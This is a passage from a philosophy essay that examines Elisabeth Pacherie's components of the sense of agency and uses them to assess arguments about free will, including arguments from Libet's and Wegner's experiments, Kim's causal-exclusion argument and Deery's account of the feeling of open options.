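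Most people's definitions of free will centre on choice, but none of Pacherie's five components represents it. Freedom from constraint has no clear place in her taxonomy either, since a man who hands his wallet to a robber may carry out his intention perfectly.

Other answers overlap with Pacherie's scheme. Following one's desires and thinking ahead belong with D-intentions. The 6 per cent of students who mentioned control over their actions may have meant something like her sense of control, but they could equally have meant self-control or not being controlled by others. When Monroe and Malle challenged the students, one replied, "I make the impulses happen, they don't decide for me". This is close to the sense of intentional causation, but the student claimed to be the cause and did not say that an intention was.

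None of the categories in these definitions corresponds to the sense of initiation, awareness of one's movements or the effort of keeping an action on course. People may take these for granted. Of the 39 members of the public whom Monroe and Malle interviewed, 22 per cent said that a robot with free will would need to be able to move about, and 37 per cent said that physical limitations such as paralysis could take free will away. Being able to act therefore matters to some people's idea of free will, even if they don't mention what acting feels like.

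Researchers could find out more by asking participants about people who have lost one component and kept the others. Examples include a woman whose anarchic hand takes a glass she does not want, a driver who begins a turn and then slides on the ice, and RMB, who controlled her responses without feeling effort. If participants said that RMB acted of her own free will but the woman with the anarchic hand did not, the feeling of effort would matter less to their concept of free will than the ability to start or stop a movement.

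## Arguments about free will once the components are separated

Epiphenomenalism is the view that conscious states have causes but no effects. Scientists who conclude that conscious will has no effects often add that free will is therefore an illusion. Elzein (2020), in *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, points out that the steps between these two claims are unclear. If we write out the steps, we can ask which of the experiences Pacherie distinguishes would be illusory.

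### The argument from Libet's experiments

Libet's finding about the readiness potential counts against free will only if several other claims are true:

1. In Libet's task, the brain activity that starts the movement begins before the person is aware of intending to move.
2. If something else has already started a movement, the conscious intention did not start it.
3. So conscious intentions did not start the movements in Libet's task.
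4. Other voluntary actions start in the same way.
5. A person acts freely only if a conscious intention starts the action.
6. So nobody acts freely.

The first premise relies on Libet's view that the readiness potential marks the brain's decision to move, and Schurger's model contradicts that view. The fourth premise is doubtful because Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, a situation that is unusual outside a laboratory.

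The fifth premise is a claim about what freedom requires, and no recording of brain activity could support it. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to phone her sister on Friday, thinks about what to say, and on Friday picks up the phone while half listening to the radio. She may have no conscious intention at the moment she reaches for the phone, but few people would deny that she acts freely.

*Mental Causation after Libet and Soon* notes that people often cite Libet's experiment, and a later one by John-Dylan Haynes and his team, as proof that consciousness plays no causal role in choice. Libet himself denied only that conscious will starts a movement, and thought that people could still consciously veto it. In 2013 Filevich, Kühn and Haggard reported that earlier brain activity also predicts decisions to hold back. If earlier activity is enough to rule out a conscious decision as the cause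 of moving, it should also rule out a conscious veto as the cause of holding back.

### The argument from Wegner's experiments

The argument from Wegner's work does not depend on timing:

1. People sometimes feel that they willed a movement they did not cause, and sometimes cause a movement without feeling that they willed it.
2. The best explanation is that people infer that they willed an action, because a fitting thought came first and they noticed no other cause.
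3. If the feeling comes from an inference of this kind, conscious intentions do not cause actions.
4. Free will requires conscious intentions to cause actions.
5. So nobody has free will.

Pacherie rejects the second premise, but the third premise is weaker. Someone who sees a ball hit a window and infers that it broke the glass is usually right. People could likewise infer, correctly, that their intentions cause their actions. Mistakes in unusual cases show only that the inference can go wrong.

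Wegner may not have accepted the third premise. Many philosophers read him as an epiphenomenalist about intentions, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation, but Marvan argues that they misread him. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner compared the experience of willing to "a kind of compass" that alerts people to actions that are probably their own. If he meant only that this experience does not produce the action, he left open whether the intention does. The comparison even allows the experience an indirect effect on action, since a captain steers a ship by its compass.

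The table shows what would follow for each experience if every premise except the one about free will were true.

| Experience | Libet's argument | Wegner's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Having an intention | Accurate, though the person becomes aware of it late | Accurate, because the thought does occur |
| Initiation | Mistaken, if she feels that a conscious intention started the movement | Mistaken, if the feeling implies that her intention had an effect |
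| Intentional causation | Mistaken only if the early brain activity bypassed her intention | Mistaken about her intention causing her movement, but not about her movement causing its effect |
| Control | Unaffected, because the evidence concerns the time before the movement | Mistaken about deliberate corrections, but not about automatic ones |
| Freedom | Mistaken only if the early activity had already settled when she would move | Not directly affected, because the experiments did not test whether she had other options |

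Libet's argument mainly threatens the sense of initiation, and Pacherie's account offers a possible reply even there. On her account, a P-intention exists before the person is aware of it, so it could start the movement even though the awareness comes too late to do so. Wegner's argument has wider consequences because anyone who denies that conscious intentions have effects must also deny that they guide a movement once it has begun.

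### Reliable experience and idle awareness

Pacherie assumes that the experience of acting is closely connected to the control of action, and this supports a reply to Wegner. If a match between desired, predicted and actual states makes a person feel in control, and the same match occurs when her action is going well, then the feeling will usually be right. It will sometimes be wrong, for example when an experimenter withholds information she normally has. The experience of acting would then be reliable but fallible, like sight, which we do not call an illusion just because a straight stick looks bent in water.

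The reply is strongest for the sense of control, where Pacherie explains how the feeling of control and actual control could have a common source. But the hidden arrows made people feel more in control without giving them more control, so the feeling and actual control do not share all their sources. The reply is weakest for the feeling that an intention causes a movement, because Wegner attacked this feeling and Pacherie proposes no detailed mechanism for it.

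A reliable experience may also have no effect on the action. A speedometer is accurate because it is connected to the parts that move the car, but the car would go just as fast without it. A sceptic can accept that the sense of agency is accurate in the same way and still maintain that awareness plays no part in producing the action. The common source of the experience and the action therefore helps answer the charge that the experience is an illusion, but not the charge that it has no effect.

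A speedometer does affect the car's speed when the driver looks at it and slows down. To answer the second charge, Pacherie needs to say what people use their awareness for.

### What conscious intentions are for

In *Conscious Intentions* (2015), Pacherie considered three earlier views of why people have conscious intentions. Michael Bratman thought they have a practical purpose, because they let people deliberate before they are short of time and make future actions predictable enough to coordinate. On a view inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, intentions let people know what they are doing without observing themselves. David Velleman suspected that intentions have no purpose of their own. A creature that is curious about its surroundings, and realises that it is part of them, will want to understand its own behaviour. He thought the capacity to form intentions could be a by-product of this.

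Velleman also found gaps in Bratman's view. A voter may have good reason to start thinking about an election early, but little reason to settle on a candidate before she reaches the booth. Spontaneous actions are a bigger problem for the view, since they involve an intention but no advance planning. Pacherie agreed that Bratman had left out something practical, which she argued was the control of actions already under way.

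People need this control because their beliefs are often wrong or incomplete. Someone visiting a colleague may go to the wrong office or push a door that she should pull. Her motor system corrects many small errors automatically, but Pacherie argues that this is not enough when the disturbance is too large, or when the levels of intention represent the action differently and are no longer coordinated. Her example is the experiment in which a red and a green target swapped colours. Participants told to follow the green one managed to, but took noticeably longer, because the motor system could not make this correction by itself.

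Following Harry Frankfurt, Pacherie counts an action as intentionally controlled if the person would have consciously corrected it had automatic corrections failed. This holds even if the person never needed to intervene, and Pacherie does not claim that conscious corrections are frequent.

Working with other people makes greater demands. Pacherie describes a study by Herbert Clark in which two people, Ann and Burton, had to assemble a television stand without having planned how. Ann asked whether they should put in a cross bar, and Burton agreed. They continued this way, with one proposing a step and the other accepting or changing it. People can also coordinate automatically, but this may hinder them. Steve Reich's *Drumming* requires musicians to play the same pattern out of step, so they have to resist falling into time with each other.

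Ann could not have told Burton what she meant to do next without access to her own intention. This is Pacherie's best case for saying that awareness has a function, because the function is hard to describe here without mentioning awareness. Pacherie speculates that conscious control became established in humans because it made cooperation easier, but she calls this part of her account a "creation myth", since it probably can't be checked. She later clarified that her claims about what intentions do now are ordinary empirical claims.

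The colour experiment is evidence for a slower kind of control that depends on the person's instructions. It does not show that awareness itself makes the correction, because some brain process that normally accompanies awareness might do so.

### Dreßing's objection and Pacherie's answer

Dreßing raised a more general form of this difficulty in *Conscious Intentions*, a commentary with the same main title as Pacherie's paper. If conscious intentions help to control movements, a mental state has a physical effect. This seems to conflict with causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

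Dreßing relies on an argument by Jaegwon Kim, which is easier to follow with an example from Pacherie. Suppose a woman's intention to go to London on Monday causes her to form an intention to buy a train ticket.

1. Each intention has a physical basis in her brain that is sufficient for it.
2. The first intention can therefore produce the second only by producing the brain state on which the second depends.
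3. By causal closure, that brain state already has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state underlying the first intention.
4. Unless the second brain state has two sufficient causes, the first intention has nothing left to do.

Dreßing thought this was a greater problem for Pacherie than for Bratman or Anscombe, because she took their accounts to concern only how mental states relate to one another. Pacherie replied that they have the same problem. Even if a plan leads only to another plan, as in the London example, one mental state has to cause another. Velleman had made a similar point about Anscombe's view. The intention to move a toe gives a person knowledge of what she is doing only if it reliably makes the toe move.

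Dreßing also cited Libet-style experiments, but mentioned one contrary result. In 2013 Zschorlich and Köhling used a magnetic pulse to produce a tiny muscle twitch, and found that the hand moved more strongly if the person already intended to move it. Intending to move apparently prepares the motor cortex, though the result does not show that the intention had to be conscious.

Dreßing suggested that a conscious intention and the preparation of a movement might develop in parallel and influence each other. She also proposed looking for the causal power of an intention "while being conscious and not because of being conscious". A conscious intention could then be effective, contrary to the sceptic, even if its being conscious made no difference. Bayne makes the stronger claim that volition is essentially conscious. He appeals to the anarchic hand, whose movements are purposeful but unwilled,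 which gives some reason to doubt that willing can be unconscious. However, the patient's plans also fail to guide the hand, so a lack of awareness may not be why the movements are unwilled.

Pacherie's answer in *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* has two parts. She first specifies what she means by "conscious". Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Pacherie's claims concern access consciousness, which she expects science to explain in terms of computational or neural mechanisms.

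Second, she adopted Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers a movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they make moving the mouse have that effect. Dretske held that mental states are structuring causes of behaviour. Physical and mental explanations then do not compete, because a physical trigger explains why a movement happened when it did, while a mental state explains why the person made that kind of movement rather than another in those circumstances.

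This works well against the argument from Libet's experiments. A participant who agrees to flex her wrist sets herself up so that a random rise in brain activity makes her flex her wrist rather than kick. The rise explains when she moves, and her intention explains what she does. Pacherie concludes that "we don't need intentions to initiate actions" for them to help cause actions. In her model, each level of intention sets up the one below, and conscious control during the action revises the setup if it is inadequate.

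The distinction works less well against Kim's argument. A computer's programming consists of physical states of the machine, and the setup in a participant's brain is presumably physical too. Kim could therefore ask what her intention adds to the physical setup, just as he asked what it adds to the physical trigger. Pacherie says she has no "new, unassailable solution" to the problem of mental causation, and that Dretske's account needs much more work, particularly on how the setup can change quickly enough for flexible behaviour. But Kim's argument applies to minds in general, and if it succeeded, thirst and belief would have no effects either. Libet's and Wegner's results do not support that argument.

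Pacherie leaves part of the sceptic's charge unanswered because she limits her claim to access consciousness. Her taxonomy classifies feelings, but her defence covers intentions as available information. When a car slides on ice, the driver can use the information that it is not responding, and he steers differently. Pacherie sets aside questions about phenomenal consciousness, including whether the feeling of losing control contributes anything beyond this information.

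### Does the feeling of freedom conflict with determinism?

Another argument for an illusion concerns the feeling of having open options. Deery and Nahmias imagine a parent who has promised to play soccer with the children on a day off. A colleague calls, probably needing help with a client, and the parent feels able to either accept or decline the call. Suppose the parent feels that both are possible with everything up to that moment exactly the same. If determinism is true, that feeling must be mistaken, and people would be under an illusion for much of their waking lives.

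John Searle held in 1984 that ordinary action does feel like this. He thought we sense that we could be doing something else with "all other conditions remaining the same", and that this is why we are so convinced of our free will. C. A. Campbell described his own experience similarly, and some libertarians treat such experiences as evidence, though not proof, that people have libertarian free will. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum had taken a different view in 1952. He thought we can learn from the feeling only that we acted on our strongest desire and could have acted differently if another motive had prevailed.

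Other philosophers think the experience is too thin to support either side. Shaun Nichols called it too "anemic" to require determinism to be false, and Bayne doubts that an experience could represent a choice as undetermined. This would explain why careful philosophers disagree about what they find when they introspect. But many people judge that their experience conflicts with determinism, so anyone who thinks it does not must explain why they make this mistake.

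Terry Horgan's explanation is that people misinterpret their experience. He distinguishes paying attention to an experience from forming a judgment about it. By paying attention, a person can tell that her experience does not present her choice as determined by her earlier states. She may then wrongly judge that it presents her choice as *not* determined by them. Similarly, someone who doesn't see any wires holding up a stage prop could wrongly think she sees that there are none.

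Horgan adds that the standards for calling an action free depend on the context. In everyday life, people competently distinguish free actions from those of someone at gunpoint or with an irresistible addiction, without considering determinism. Once a philosopher asks whether determinism rules out freedom, the standards rise so high that no determined action seems free, and this also affects how people judge their own experience. The first part of his explanation is convincing as a warning about introspection. The second assumes that the everyday standards are the right ones. A libertarian would dispute this, and could say that people ignore determinism in everyday life because they assume it is false.

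Deery has made two other proposals. In the first, he accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the experience is libertarian, but denies that determinism would make it wholly inaccurate. He follows David Chalmers's account of colour. A red apple looks as if a simple redness is spread over its surface, but physics gives us no reason to believe in such a property. Chalmers concludes that the experience would be perfectly accurate only in an imaginary "Eden" where apples had this simple redness, but that it is imperfectly accurate if the apple has whatever property normally causes things to look red. Deery suggests that the experience of freedom is also imperfectly accurate if the person has whatever property normally goes with it or causes it, and that property could exist in a deterministic world.

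This standard may be too easy to meet. If the unconscious processes Wegner described normally caused the feeling of freedom, the feeling would seem accurate simply because those processes had occurred. Deery partly answers this by comparing free choice to a natural kind, such as water. The feeling would refer to the capacities people actually use when they choose in ordinary circumstances, and people would lack freedom if those capacities did not belong together as a kind. It could therefore turn out that nobody is free, though not because of determinism.

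In the second proposal, Deery denies that the experience is libertarian and explains why it seems so. The explanation starts from prospection, the mental simulation of possible futures in order to decide what to do. The parent with the phone might think, "If I answer, I'll miss the game. If I don't, the meeting may go badly." In a deterministic world, two equations could describe the situation:

choice = *f*(past)

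outcome = *g*(choice, circumstances)

To compare the options, the parent tries out "answer" and "decline" as values of the choice, using only the second equation because the first would allow only one value. People who model a choice this way treat it as free to vary. If a researcher then asks them to think of the same choice as determined, the two models seem to conflict, so they judge that their experience rules out determinism. But both equations can be true. Jenann Ismael compares the two models to views of one building from close up and from far away.

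Deery adds that the options seem especially open because people ignore much of what they know while deliberating. J. J. C. Smart had pointed out that when we say a plate that fell "could have broken", we may mean only that, for all we knew, it would break. The parent's options are open in this sense too. But the parent also ignores known causes of the choice, such as a habit of giving in to colleagues, and this makes the options seem more open than ignorance alone would.

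Of these accounts, Deery's second proposal fits Pacherie's scheme best, because it could explain the sense of having open options, which her comparators do not. The forward model used in planning could produce this feeling at the level of D-intentions if it predicts the consequences of several options while treating the choice as free to vary. Pacherie does not include this step in her taxonomy, but with it the feeling of freedom would come from the processes that prepare action, as her approach requires.

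The proposal could also be tested. Deery's account of prospection comes from psychologists who think it becomes conscious mainly when a person's values conflict. If so, people should be most aware of having open options when they are torn. Yet the people in Westcott's surveys reported feeling least free in such cases. Perhaps they felt that both options were open but that the decision was not easily theirs to make. To find out, researchers would have to ask about these two parts of the feeling separately.

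### Which component is missing when an action is not free?

The next table applies Pacherie's scheme to cases where people might say that someone did not act freely, and to one where they probably would not. Pacherie does not use the scheme this way, and the entries are judgments about typical cases, not experimental results.

| Case | What the person keeps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A man hands his wallet to an armed robber | Awareness of action and the senses of intentional causation, initiation and control | An acceptable alternative, and probably the feeling that the choice is up to him |
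| A woman who meant to stop at a pharmacy drives straight home out of habit | Control of the car and some awareness of her immediate goals | Guidance by her D-intention, though she does not feel its absence at the time |
| A smoker who has resolved to quit gives in and lights a cigarette | Awareness of action and the sense of initiation, with smooth control of her movements | Rational control, because her P-intention conflicts with her D-intention |
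| A patient's anarchic hand takes a glass that she does not want | The sense of ownership and awareness of what the hand is doing | The senses of initiation and control, and so the sense of agency |
| A driver turns onto an icy road and the car slides | The sense of having started the turn | Situational control |

The man at gunpoint is the hardest case for defining free action by Pacherie's components, because he has all of them. He might even feel that he has two open options, since he could refuse and risk being shot. His lack of freedom has to do with who set the options and how bad the alternative is. Pacherie's components describe how he carries out his intention, but not whether he had a fair chance to form a different one.

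The scheme shows how the slip differs from the anarchic hand, though both are unintended in some sense. The woman in the car makes each turn on purpose and has lost track only of her plan. Pacherie suggested that when someone forgets why she went to the kitchen, familiarity with such lapses may lead her to infer that she had some purpose, which helps preserve her sense of acting for a purpose. The patient with the anarchic hand cannot regard its movement as a lapse of her own, because she never felt that she began it. It would be natural to say that the driver forgot and that the patient did not act at all, rather than call either simply "unfree".

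Addiction does not always involve the same loss. A smoker who has no wish to quit has no D-intention that smoking conflicts with, so she may have all of the components. If we still think she is not free, it is presumably because she could not stop if she tried, which is a fact about her abilities that she may be unaware of.

A person can also lose a component without any question arising about free will, as the driver of the sliding car does. People would normally say that he lost control of the car, not that he turned onto the road unfreely. RMB, who felt no effort in the colour-word task, is another example. Pacherie's components can therefore distinguish several ways an action can fail to go as the person intends, but none of them is missing in every case of unfreedom, and losing one does not always make an action unfree.

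### Pacherie's own position

Pacherie told Derchi in 2019 that Libet's arguments did not disprove free will and that she had always avoided the subject. She added that if she had to defend free will, she would be "some kind of compatibilist" rather than a libertarian.

She made this remark conditionally, in an interview, and did not argue for compatibilism or say which kind she had in mind. Her theory of action does not commit her to it either. Comparators and forward models could work in a deterministic world, which suits a compatibilist, but a libertarian could accept all three levels of intention and add that some of the decisions that produce D-intentions are undetermined.

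She has not developed the remark into a theory in her later work. Her 2025 study with Pech and others tested what makes an action feel willed, not whether freedom is compatible with determinism. The publisher's summary of her 2026 book, *Agency*, does not mention free will.

### From feeling to control and responsibility

Bayne and Pacherie distinguish between describing the everyday view of agency, explaining how the mind produces that view, and determining how far it is correct. They call the third task the substantive project. Pacherie's taxonomy belongs mainly to the first two, but the woman who drives past the pharmacy shows why the third is also needed. She feels in control all the way home, and she does control the car, but her plan has stopped guiding her.

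Moral responsibility is a separate question, because praise and blame do not closely follow the components of the sense of agency. If the woman was supposed to collect medicine for a sick child, others may reasonably blame her for forgetting it, even though she never felt she was choosing to leave it behind. Few people would blame the man at gunpoint for giving up his wallet, even though his sense of agency has all its components.

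Deery and Nahmias separate the experience of freedom from responsibility for another reason. Most philosophers agree that people could be responsible in several senses even if determinism were true. They mainly disagree about whether anyone deserves blame or punishment simply for what they did, regardless of any good the blame or punishment might do. A sceptic about this kind of desert could accept that people's intentions guide their actions and that people usually feel in control because they are. Answering the sceptic would require showing that this control is enough to make people deserve blame or punishment. That is a moral claim, and no theory of how actions feel can establish it.
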